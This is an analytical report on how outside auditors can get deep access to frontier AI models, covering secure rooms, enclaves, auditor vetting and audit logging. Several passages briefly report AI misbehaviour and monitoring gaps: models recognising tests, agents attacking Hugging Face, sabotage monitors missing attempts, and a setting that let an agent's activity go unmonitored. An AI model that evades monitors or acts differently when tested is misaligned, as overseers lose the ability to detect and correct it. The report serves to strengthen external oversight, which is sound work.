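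As part of their New York lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* searched its training data for their articles, using virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI ran for them. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased programs and search results from one of the machines, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its original folders and file names, so it could not be used to reliably trace where the articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI attributed the problem to a settings change the newspapers had requested, and said there was no reason to believe any files were actually lost.

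Auditors who keep all their work on a developer's machines run the same risk, even if the developer is honest. They need a backup that the developer cannot delete or alter, such as a locked drive that stays in the room.

These cases show that a company can let opponents inspect valuable secrets and carry on with its business. They are a weaker precedent for how well a voluntary audit would work, because a judge can order a company to grant access, settle disputes about exports and punish anyone who breaks the rules, while an invited auditor can only complain or leave. Reading code or searching text is also simpler than experimenting on a model. It requires only a few standard programs, whereas AI auditors often don't know which program they will need until they have seen the first results.

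### Managed access in arms control

Weapons inspectors have a similar problem, because a factory or military site may contain secrets that have nothing to do with the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a member state to demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state can then use "managed access" to protect its secrets. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random, or, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into a particular area. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products.

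The restriction on samples is a good model for an export rule. An inspector checking whether a plant made nerve gas doesn't need the full recipe for its legal products. Similarly, an auditor could run an agreed analysis on all of a model's activations and take away only the result, if that is all the audit needs. Selecting documents at random could also help, because a developer that doesn't know which 20 of its 500 test reports the auditor will open can't tidy up only those 20.

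The Convention also requires an inspected state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. A developer that refuses to show its training code could likewise be required to offer another way to answer the auditor's question, such as running a search that the auditor has written. Without such a requirement, a developer could refuse access and still claim to be offering managed access.

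No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so governments have tested these rules mainly in exercises. Inspectors also know in advance which chemicals they are looking for, whereas AI auditors may be looking for a behaviour that nobody has described. The auditors therefore need to explore more, and an answer of "present" or "absent" is less useful to them.

### Remote interfaces and mock models

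Secure rooms are expensive because auditors have to travel to them and the developer has to staff them. Only a few people can use a room at once. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer testing on the developer's premises but call it "currently unfeasible", so they focus on securing remote testing for both parties and consider enclaves, bandwidth limits and signed hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing even one weight would change the hash of the whole model.

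With a remote interface, the auditor sends an instruction such as "run these prompts and return the average activation in layer 40" and receives only the result. The developer can let auditors run any program on a remote computer but restrict what they can export, or it can accept only a short menu of commands. Letting them run any program gives them nearly as much freedom as a secure room. A short menu is easier to secure but may leave out the test they need.

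Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an interface of the more limited kind that runs inside an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that auditors can use it to record activations, steer the model by changing them, and compute gradients with respect to the input. They can also study expert routing, which is how some models choose which parts of the network process each token. Separate controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave. These functions would be enough for the test for unspoken recognition and many gradient-based attacks. They do not include fine-tuning, so the design provides less than the white-box access at Charnock and colleagues' highest level.

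*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an architecture with the same main elements and three ways to deploy it, each dividing trust differently between the parties. Its abstract describes the enclave technology as "production-ready" but says that someone still has to build and test the interface for auditors. The missing interface is a large gap because it determines which audits are possible.

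The main security weakness of remote access is that the developer does not control where the auditor works. Somebody could photograph the screen or log in with a stolen password. Hurel and colleagues also list misconfigured cloud storage as a danger. An offline room largely prevents outsiders from exploiting a stolen password or misconfigured storage, although a careless employee can still put the wrong file on the room's workstation.

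Mock models save time in all these arrangements. The developer provides a stand-in that accepts the same commands as the real model, and the auditor uses it to write and debug the test on their own computers. The final test then runs on the real model, possibly without the auditor seeing any intermediate results. This is quite safe for the developer and works well when the auditor knows exactly what to measure.

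Testing code on a mock model works less well for exploration. The auditor can check that a script runs, but not that it measures the right thing in the real model. A classifier that detects when a small open model recognizes a test might fail completely on a larger model, and the auditor would need several rounds on the real one to find out why. A mock can also reveal details of the real model's architecture, because an auditor writing code to read particular layers needs to know their number and size unless the interface hides them. A developer that keeps its architecture secret even from trusted auditors, as Anthropic does, could supply a mock with a false number of layers if the auditor's code didn't depend on that number.

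### How a secure enclave works

Secure rooms and remote interfaces protect the developer from the auditor. An enclave can also keep the auditor's test questions secret from the developer. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and make the test worthless.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* defines an enclave by three properties. Even the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory. Debugging functions are off, so nobody can monitor or alter a program from outside. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement that it is running the expected code.

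*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how a chip can prove that it is genuine and keep an enclave's memory private. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud company that opened its own server and read the memory would find only encrypted data.

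For the attestation, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The auditor can build the same software from public source code, compute its hashes, and compare them with the signed ones. The auditor sends the test questions only if all the hashes match, using a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.

An attestation identifies the code an enclave is running but doesn't make that code safe, since the code could still copy everybody's data to the internet. Both parties therefore need to read and approve the code, but the developer's code for running the model and the auditor's code for scoring it may both be trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each party black out the secret portions of its code, while a tool checks that those portions call only functions on an approved list. These functions are elementary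 operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere. Each party then knows that the other's hidden code can't leak its secrets, even though it doesn't know what that code does.

According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, software has an advantage over human inspectors because all parties can examine its code down to the last byte, while nobody can give a similar guarantee about a person. That is true of code simple enough to read, but the parties to the most advanced trial so far could not inspect all the code.

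### The 2026 enclave trial

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that trial for Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, ran on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

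The 2026 trial was a clear advance on one in 2024 by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the software used in both, because both sides now had sensitive material to protect. The earlier trial used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Its model was GPT-2, an old open model, and Trask and colleagues report that the test data had five rows. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes GPT-2 as a proxy for Anthropic's own model.

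However, the auditors in the 2026 trial only sent questions and read answers, as any customer could, so they did not get deep access. The enclave mainly hid their questions from Google. The trial is good evidence that a developer will put a commercial model in an enclave for outsiders to test, but not that it would let them read the model's activations there.

The protection of the questions also had weaknesses. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because Google would have had to rewrite too much of its software to run the model with only public, approved functions. AVERI agreed to proceed anyway. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Enclave users normally assume that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not conspire against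 them. Here, the cloud company had also developed the model, so AVERI had to trust the company it wanted to keep from seeing the questions. Trask and colleagues disclose all these weaknesses and plan to work on them. Running the test in another company's cloud would remove one of them, but Google would then have to trust that company's enclave with its weights.

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that confidential computing has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still provides significant "defence-in-depth", meaning an extra barrier behind other ones. By that standard, a developer should not put its most valuable weights in an enclave on a machine it would otherwise consider unsafe.

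### What enclaves cost

Encryption slows a model down by amounts that vary widely with the equipment and software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that two open models took about 21% to 30% longer to respond in an enclave and produced 18% to 21% less text in the same time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a

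 performance loss on newer chips of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have a commercial interest in the result.

These figures are for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma explain why an enclave causes a larger slowdown when someone reads the model's activations. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, so it rarely has to communicate with the main processor. Their activation-reading tool, which UK AISI developed, cannot work with the recording, so the processor has to issue the instructions one at a time. An enclave encrypts every exchange between the two chips, which adds a delay each time. For GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, the enclave added 6.7% to the running time in normal use and 33.4% with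 the tool attached.

The tool added much more delay than the enclave. In the one set of timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma give in seconds, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 with the tool, and 2.168 with both the tool and the enclave. An auditor who wants activations would therefore face most of the delay even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better-designed tool could avoid part of it by slowing down only the layers that the auditor wants to read. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, but their figures do not make the platform look good.

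A slowdown of a third is tolerable for an audit that lasts 20 working days, since the auditors spend much of that time planning and reading. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. OpenMined goes further and claims that the remaining obstacle to deep audits is institutional design, and no longer "physics or economics". It makes this claim in its invitation to a November 2026 event in Brussels, where it and Pour Demain plan to propose a European trial with a leading developer. The claim is too optimistic, because the interface for auditors remains largely unbuilt and the published trial with a commercial model used one chip. Most of the people making such claims also build or sell the technology. Alejandro Tlaie, who did Pour Demain's research and co-wrote two of the papers on secure access discussed here, joined OpenMined in September 2026.

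*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds broad academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible. It also finds that developers have put less into practice than is possible.

### Choosing between them

The table gives a rough comparison, on the assumption that the developer sets up each arrangement competently.

| Arrangement | Flexibility for the auditor | Main remaining leak | Main cost | Can the auditor confirm the model? |
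|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | High, if the auditor may write code there | What people remember | Travel, staff and waiting for exports | Only with a hash or comparison tests |
| Remote interface | From high to low, depending on the commands it accepts | Stolen logins, photographs of the screen, careless exports | Building and monitoring the interface | Only with a hash or comparison tests |
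| Mock model, then one run on the real one | Low for exploration, high for a planned test | Details of the design that the mock reveals | Building the mock and repeating failed runs | No, unless combined with another check |
| Secure enclave | Low to medium, since both sides approve the code | Flaws in the hardware or approved code | Code review, suitable chips and slower analysis | Yes, for the weights in the enclave, if the software checks their hash |

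A secure room is usually the best place to read documents and explore a model, because auditors can change what they examine as they work. An enclave is better for a fixed test with secret questions. A remote interface that accepts the auditor's own code would be the most practical choice for most analyses of activations, provided the developer restricts exports and ties each login to an approved device.

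Confirming that auditors have the right model is harder than the last column suggests. A developer could give auditors a well-behaved version and sell a different one, or confuse the two by mistake. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but the enclave can prove only that it loaded a file with a certain hash. The auditor still needs evidence that customers use that same file.

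*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the developer and auditor load the model, test code and data into an enclave, which runs the test and signs the result for a public registry. Users could then check that the system they are using is the one that passed. This would require the developer to serve its customers from attested hardware as well, a much bigger commitment than setting up one enclave for an audit.

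Without that, auditors can send the same few hundred prompts to the model in the room and the public one, then compare the answers or, better, the probabilities behind each word. This would catch an accidental mix-up, and close agreement would make a crude substitution unlikely. It would not rule out a version that differs only in rare situations, and the test can't be run before release, when there is no public model.

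*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) considers verifiable confidential computing as a way to check compliance with AI agreements between states. States would have even less reason than auditors to trust an attestation signed by the other side's company.

### When the auditor needs a tool that the rules forbid

Suppose the classifier shows, on the eighth day of a four-week audit, that the model recognises some tests. The auditor now wants to know what the model represents about them, and asks to use an activation verbalizer like the one Anthropic built for Mythos Preview. The tool is not on the room's approved list. It needs several hundred software packages from the internet, any of which could contain malicious code, and the developer's security staff say they need three weeks to review it.

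The staff's concern is reasonable, because someone who wanted the weights could hide a program in an obscure package and wait for an auditor to bring it in. But if the auditor has to wait three weeks for a package to be approved, the audit will end before the test begins, and the report will describe a worrying sign without explaining it. The parties base the approved list on what they expect to find, so it is most restrictive when an audit turns up something new.

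The developer could offer to have its own engineer run the analysis. This would be quick, especially if the developer already has a similar tool, but the auditor would have to trust the engineer to run the right test on the right data. The auditor could check the work by hiding a few prompts with known answers among the rest, but the developer would still learn exactly what the auditor suspects.

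Auditors could also write a simpler tool in the room, using only functions that the developer has already approved. This works for a classifier or a steering experiment, which need only basic arithmetic, but it probably won't produce a good verbalizer in two weeks. Even Google decided that rewriting its own software to use only approved functions was too much work for the 2026 trial.

A better solution is to check what leaves the room more strictly than what enters it. The developer can put the unreviewed tool on a machine with no network connection, give it recorded activations but not the weights, and erase the machine afterwards. A malicious program could then leak data only through its results, so the export reviewer should accept only short text or small tables from it and should not run any file it produced. A program could still hide a few hundred bytes in a table of numbers. That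 is far too little to steal a terabyte of weights. It is enough for a training secret, but recorded activations are unlikely to contain the company's training notes.

Running the auditor's tool on an isolated machine would not work if the tool has to change the weights or compute gradients through the whole model, because that machine would then need a copy of the model and enough chips to run it. The developer could then reasonably insist on a review of the tool, so the parties should agree before the audit how long a review may take, who will do it, and whether the audit's end date moves if it runs late. If the developer still refuses to allow the tool, it should offer another test that addresses the same question, and the auditor should be able to name in the report the tool and the question it would have answered.

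## Vetting auditors and restricting their other work

An auditor who takes no files out of a secure room may still know how the developer trained its model, so developers care who the auditors are and whom else they work for. Possible safeguards include background checks, bans on working for a rival at the same time, and waiting periods between jobs.

### Four tests of an auditor

People use the word "vetting" for four different tests, and an auditor can pass some of them and fail others.

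| Test | What it asks | Usual evidence | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Would this person steal secrets, or give them up under pressure? | Background check, security clearance | The developer |
| Competence | Can this person run the tests and interpret the results? | Past work, accreditation | Both the developer and the public |
| Independence from the developer | Can this person afford to report bad news? | Disclosure of funding, shares and job plans | The public |
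| Absence of ties to rivals | Could a competitor gain from what this person learns? | Disclosure of other clients, exclusivity, waiting periods | The developer |

The last column is a simplification, since the theft of a dangerous model would harm the public too. But it helps explain how developers and critics can both demand stricter vetting and mean opposite things by it. A former engineer who still owns shares in the company would probably pass a background check, and she knows the systems better than any outsider, but she would lose money if her report were damning. An outspoken critic of the company may have no such conflict, but the company may not trust him with its secrets.

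Most of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend protect developers. They include security screening of staff, access that depends on clearance, "IP non-compete clauses" and a check of the evaluation organisation's own security before it gets access. That is reasonable for a list of security controls, but a developer could apply all of them and still pick an auditor that depends on it for money.

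Readers of an audit usually can't check the auditors' backgrounds or conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out this information.

### Knowledge that leaves with the auditor

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) distinguishes the tacit knowledge that auditors carry away in memory from explicit knowledge, such as the details of a company's research strategy. Its examples of tacit knowledge include how engineers approach security problems and how they improve AI agents' performance. Auditors who work in the developer's offices may also overhear conversations unrelated to the audit.

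If an engineer mentions to an auditor that the developer spent six months on a training method that failed, the auditor could later save a rival the same six months by saying "I wouldn't bother with that". The auditor would not need to carry anything out on a device, and might not even notice the disclosure. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping auditors away from unrelated teams, but for information the auditors need, it can only choose who learns it and restrict what those people do next.

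The simplest such rule is to show the most sensitive material to a few named people. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information on-site with only part of the audit team, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. If two of eight auditors read the training methods and the methods later leak, there are only two people on that team to question, which should make both of them careful. But the other six have to rely on what those two report, and can't correct them if they misunderstand the methods.

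### Working for two developers at once

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. One measure under discussion would bar them from working at two developers at the same time. Reuters attributed this to one unnamed person familiar with the talks and did not report detailed terms.

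The effect of such a ban depends on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. If it covers individuals, an evaluation organisation can send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, and forbid them to discuss what they see with each other. If it covers organisations, METR could not keep staff at Anthropic and also investigate an incident at OpenAI, as it did with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in July and August 2026.

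Accounting firms show that separate teams can work. For years, Ernst & Young has simultaneously audited Apple, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, although they compete. But a firm that large can easily find two teams who never meet. At an evaluation organisation with a few dozen staff, the people on both teams probably eat together and report to the same manager. A company's training methods are also more useful to a rival's engineers than its accounts are.

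Few people can do this work, and the ban would make them harder to recruit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say that judging whether a company's alignment techniques will work on its next models may take expertise comparable to that of its senior alignment researchers. Most people with that expertise could earn more by working for a developer.

Restrictions can quickly reduce the supply of available auditors. Suppose sixty people are qualified, enough to staff ten teams of six. If each assignment lasts six months and auditors must then wait a year before examining another developer, each auditor would work only six months out of every eighteen, so the sixty could staff just over three teams at a time.

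Auditors could avoid the wait by staying with one developer, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments. But they warn that working closely with a company for a long time could weaken auditors' independence, and suggest that the auditors' colleagues who don't work at the company periodically review the findings. An organisation-wide ban would make the problem worse, because an evaluation organisation with only one developer to examine could lose all its evaluation work by displeasing that developer. A rule meant to protect the developer's secrets would therefore also give the developer more power over the findings.

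Exclusivity would also make comparison harder. An auditor who has seen only one system for monitoring AI agents may find that it misses a fifth of harmful actions, but can't tell whether this is careless or the best anyone has managed. METR has collected comparable information by sending Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. An organisation allowed to work with only one developer could not do this.

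Barring individual auditors from working at two developers at once seems a reasonable condition for deep access, since it removes the easiest route for a leak and imposes a moderate burden. Extending the ban to auditing organisations does not seem reasonable, at least while there are so few of them.

### Waiting periods and shares

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before auditors may join a competitor, because a ban on simultaneous work would still let an auditor finish at one developer in June and join its rival in July.

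Their American precedents have a different purpose, though. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. Both rules protect the public, because an examiner who hopes for a job may go easy on the future employer. A wait before joining a *rival* protects the developer's secrets, and neither law requires one.

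A cooling-off period may also be hard to enforce. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job with a competitor. A federal statute imposes the restriction on bank examiners, but a private agreement between an auditor and a developer would have no such support. The evaluation organisation or an independent fund could pay auditors to stay out of the industry for a year. Direct payment from the developer would be worse because it would give auditors a financial tie to the company they had just examined.

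Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so people would also have to wait after leaving a developer before they audit. Fewer people would then judge their former colleagues' work, but former employees are some of the best auditors available. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, both used to work at OpenAI. A one-year wait would exclude few such people for long, but a permanent ban would remove much of the field's expertise.

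Bans on holding shares are easier to enforce than bans on taking jobs. In the United States, financial auditors generally may not own shares in a company they audit. An AI auditor should also avoid shares in the developer's rivals, since a harsh report could raise their value, and should not trade on unpublished findings. The ban needs an exception for broad investment funds, because most large American index funds hold Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, each of which owns part of Anthropic or OpenAI. Without that exception, the ban would disqualify almost anyone with a pension.

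### Who does the vetting

A developer can reasonably insist on vetting the people who will handle its secrets. OpenAI already does something similar in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks the identity and trustworthiness of security researchers before giving them more permissive models. But a developer that can reject individuals could use that power to exclude its critics and cite security as the reason. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts already see as a threat to independence.

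Nuclear inspections show how a state can use such a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, partly to protect industrial secrets. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors, which the agency's director said removed about a third of the most experienced ones assigned to the country. Iran's agreement with the agency gave it the right to do this without accusing any of them of spying, and Iran kept most of the benefits of formally remaining under inspection.

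The standard safeguards agreement has a partial remedy. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director refers the matter to its governing board. AI developers and auditors could similarly agree that the developer may object to a named person only for a stated reason, and that an outside body hears disputes. The audit report could also give the number of people the developer rejected, so that readers would notice if it turned away an alarming share, such as seven out of ten, rather than just one.

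Governments could instead vet auditors through security clearances, as they do with their own testers. An official who checks an auditor's finances and foreign contacts has little reason to care whether the auditor once criticised OpenAI. However, a high-level clearance often takes months, longer than many audits last. In the United States, only citizens can normally hold one, and Britain usually expects about ten years' residence for its Developed Vetting clearance. Such rules would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom AI evaluation depends. A clearance is also evidence only of trustworthiness, and doesn't show that someone can interpret a model's activations or is free of financial ties to its developer.

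A specialist body could cover more of the tests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European taskforce, independent of industry, that would vet and approve outside evaluators and periodically review their fitness. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Both proposals are modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could be fair to critics and open to foreigners, but a developer would still want some say over who reads its training notes.

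### The Huawei centre

Britain tried an unusual mixture of these arrangements with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. The centre looked for security weaknesses in equipment meant for British networks. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who were British and held Developed Vetting clearances, so they could both study Huawei's source code and discuss security threats with British intelligence.

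In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government left the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, a leading role in senior appointments. In 2014, it also set up an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. The other members came from the government and British telecoms companies. The board commissioned Ernst & Young to check every year whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

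The board's reports suggest that the arrangement did not make the centre reluctant to criticise Huawei. In July 2018, the board said that it could give only limited assurance that the national security risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently mitigated. In March 2019, it reported serious defects in the company's software engineering and no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The centre also had difficulty confirming that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. AI auditors face a similar problem in confirming that they have the right model. The British cybersecurity authorities did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state.

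So people on a company's payroll can produce findings that badly damage the company, if someone else controls the senior appointments and publishes the conclusions. This is encouraging for AI audits, because developers will probably keep paying for many of them.

The precedent also has two weaknesses. First, Huawei tolerated the centre because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain and the government could shut it out of the market. Few AI developers face a comparable threat if they refuse an audit. Second, the centre examined only Huawei. Britain had no equivalent for Ericsson or Nokia, the main alternatives, so the public learned in detail that Huawei's engineering was poor but not how much better its rivals' was. An auditor that works with only one developer can't provide that comparison, however well cleared and supervised it is.

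### Independence under the AEF-1 standard

Evaluation organisations have written their own rules on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025). SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, groups the main conditions under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

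SecureBio also describes how it meets each condition:

- It lets some companies cover the cost of a test and takes no money for others, and it discloses which in its public reports.
- It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses other possible conflicts of interest.
- No developer may have organisational or financial control over its work.
- It chooses its own methods, and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports.
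- If it thinks its access was too limited to judge some aspect of a model, its report says so.

These conditions rule out the crudest forms of influence, such as a bonus for a favourable finding. They still allow a developer to pay for its own audit, as Huawei did, and rely on disclosure to let readers judge the result. Disclosure matters most when an auditor's ties to the developer are complicated. For instance, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which has other business ties to Anthropic.

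An auditor can meet every condition and still fear losing access. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. No threat was needed to create this pressure, and no check of their staff or accounts would have detected it.

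*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues more generally that independence depends on the arrangements for an evaluation as well as on the evaluators. These arrangements include who controls the computing power, funding and access to the model, and whether evaluators can publish, replicate and continue their work. The paper recommends written access terms that last for several years. An auditor with a three-year right of access has much less to fear from annoying the developer than one who needs a new invitation for every model.

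### An auditor who has seen two companies' methods

Suppose an auditor spends the spring auditing Developer A, which has a monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage. The monitor catches 95% of staged attempts, thanks to an unpublished training method. In the autumn, the auditor audits Developer B, whose monitor catches 80%. Developer B says this is as good as current technology allows and asks whether the auditor considers the monitor adequate.

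The auditor knows that B's claim about the technology is false. Agreeing with it would mislead the public. Replying that 95% is possible would tell B that someone has solved the problem, and even without knowing the method, B could then invest in a solution with much less risk of failure. Asking whether B has tried a particular kind of training data may reveal the method itself.

The auditor can avoid most of this by judging how well the safeguard prevents the harm it targets. B's monitor misses one attempt in five. If a second safeguard stops 80% of those, and the two fail independently, 4% of attempts get past both. B passes if the parties agreed before the audit to allow up to 5%, and fails if they agreed to allow up to 1%. Either way, the auditor can answer honestly without using anything learned at A. The auditor should also test the two safeguards together, because an attempt sophisticated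 enough to evade one may well evade the other.

B's claim about current technology needs a different response. If the auditor normally confirms such claims but refuses this time, B can guess why. The auditor should therefore have a fixed policy of never commenting on what is achievable, except based on published work.

Keeping A's experience out of the choice of tests would be harder, and probably a mistake. During its first assessment inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could cause the company's monitoring to miss an AI agent's activity. An auditor who has seen a flaw like that will look for it in other audits, which makes the public safer. A reasonable contract would let auditors reuse what they learned about how safeguards fail, once the first developer has had time to fix the problem, but not what they learned about how a developer made its safeguards work.

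Someone still has to choose the 5% or the 1%, and it helps to know what good companies achieve. A standards body could collect figures from several developers and publish a summary, but with only two developers, even an average lets each work out the other's figure. If developer B knows its own figure is 80% and the average is 87.5%, it can calculate that developer A's is 95%. With five or six companies, the body could publish a typical range and reveal much less about any one of them.

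B's models might still be much safer with A's method. The auditor can ask A to publish it or license it to B, though A may refuse. If no auditor had been allowed to examine both companies, nobody outside A would have known to ask.

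## Recording and supervising what auditors do

Background checks and limits on other work make an auditor less likely to misuse a secret. Developers can also record and supervise what auditors do during the audit. The basic tool is an audit log, a dated record of each user's actions on a computer system. Charnock and colleagues suggest logs that show who connected to a server, which files they opened and which operations they performed. For a deep audit, a developer may also want to record the auditors' questions to the model, the model's answers, and any files transferred out of the system.

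All of these entries can help a developer detect a leak, but most of them also reveal something about the audit.

| Entry | What the developer could notice | What it gives away about the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Someone using a stolen password at 3 a.m. | Who works on the audit, and when |
| File opened | An auditor reading about a project outside the audit's scope | Which topics worry the auditors |
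| Code run | An attempt to copy weights | How the auditors analyse the model |
| Query to the model | A request for help with a real cyberattack | The test questions |
| Model's answer | Bulk collection of answers to train an imitation | The results, before the auditors report them |
| Export | An unusually large or encrypted file | The evidence the report will use |

Login records are the easiest for auditors and developers to accept, since they help catch misused credentials and reveal almost nothing about the tests. Recording queries and answers causes the most disagreement.

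Auditors also keep records, which worries developers. Hurel and colleagues want contracts to prohibit "distillation-style" data logging, which would help someone train an imitation of the model. But an auditor with a legitimate reason to run 100,000 prompts and save a 500-token answer to each would collect 50 million tokens of the model's output, which could be used the same way. As with activations, the simplest solution is to leave most of the data on the developer's servers.

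### Logging, monitoring, escorts and prior approval

Suppose an auditor opens 40 documents about an unreleased model on a Friday evening, although the audit covers a different one. With logging alone, the developer finds out when someone reads the log, perhaps on Monday or only after a leak. Monitoring checks actions as they happen, so it could raise an alert at the fifth document and lock the account. An escort, an employee who stays with the auditor, would probably ask about the first document. Under prior approval, the auditor couldn't open any of the documents without permission, because every action would require it.

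Logging takes none of the auditor's time, and it deters people who expect someone to read the log. But if six auditors each generate 2,000 entries a day for 20 working days, the log will contain 240,000 entries, and reading them at five seconds each would take 333 hours. In practice, a developer would check a sample and keep the rest so that, if a document leaked, the log could show who had opened it.

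Monitoring can stop a theft in progress, and might have cut short the three weeks in which an attacker used METR's stolen key. However, auditors often do unusual things as part of their work. A monitor that flagged one entry in a thousand in the log above would produce 240 alerts, or 12 per working day, nearly all of them false alarms. Investigating every alert would keep interrupting the audit, but if security staff got used to ignoring alerts, they might miss a real theft.

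An escort can notice things that happen away from the computer, such as a phone pointed at the screen. Charnock and colleagues list escorts among the safeguards that other industries use routinely. Choosing the right person is difficult because a security guard probably won't recognise a suspicious calculation, while an engineer who would recognise it will also understand what the auditors are testing.

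Requiring approval before each action prevents the most misuse, but it also slows the audit the most. An auditor who needs 30 approvals a day, at ten minutes each, will spend five hours waiting. The parties can reduce the delay by approving whole kinds of action in advance and requiring individual permission only for rare steps, such as changing the model's weights.

A developer can also approve auditors' results instead of their actions. When outside partners, including METR, studied how people use Claude, Anthropic's staff reviewed all the results by hand before sharing them, looking for risks to users' privacy and safety and for "substantive quality issues". Checking quality may have been helpful in a joint study, but in an audit of the developer itself, it would let the developer influence the findings.

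None of these measures can detect what an auditor remembers, even if a log shows how long they had a document open and an escort watched them read it.

### How linked hashes reveal tampering

A log is weak evidence if one side can secretly edit it. A developer might want to hide that its staff deleted an auditor's files, and a dishonest auditor might want to hide a download. Linked hashes make such changes visible because the software computes each entry's hash, or fingerprint, from that entry and the previous hash.

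In the toy version below, each entry gives the number of files an auditor opened in one session. Multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number of files, and keeping the last three digits gives the entry's hash. The first entry uses 500 as the previous hash. The last column shows the hashes after someone changes entry 2 from 30 files to 3.

| Entry | Files opened | Original hash | Hash after the change |
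|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 504 | 504 |
| 2 | 30, changed to 3 | 558 | 531 |
| 3 | 12 | 918 | 729 |
| 4 | 2 | 428 | 105 |

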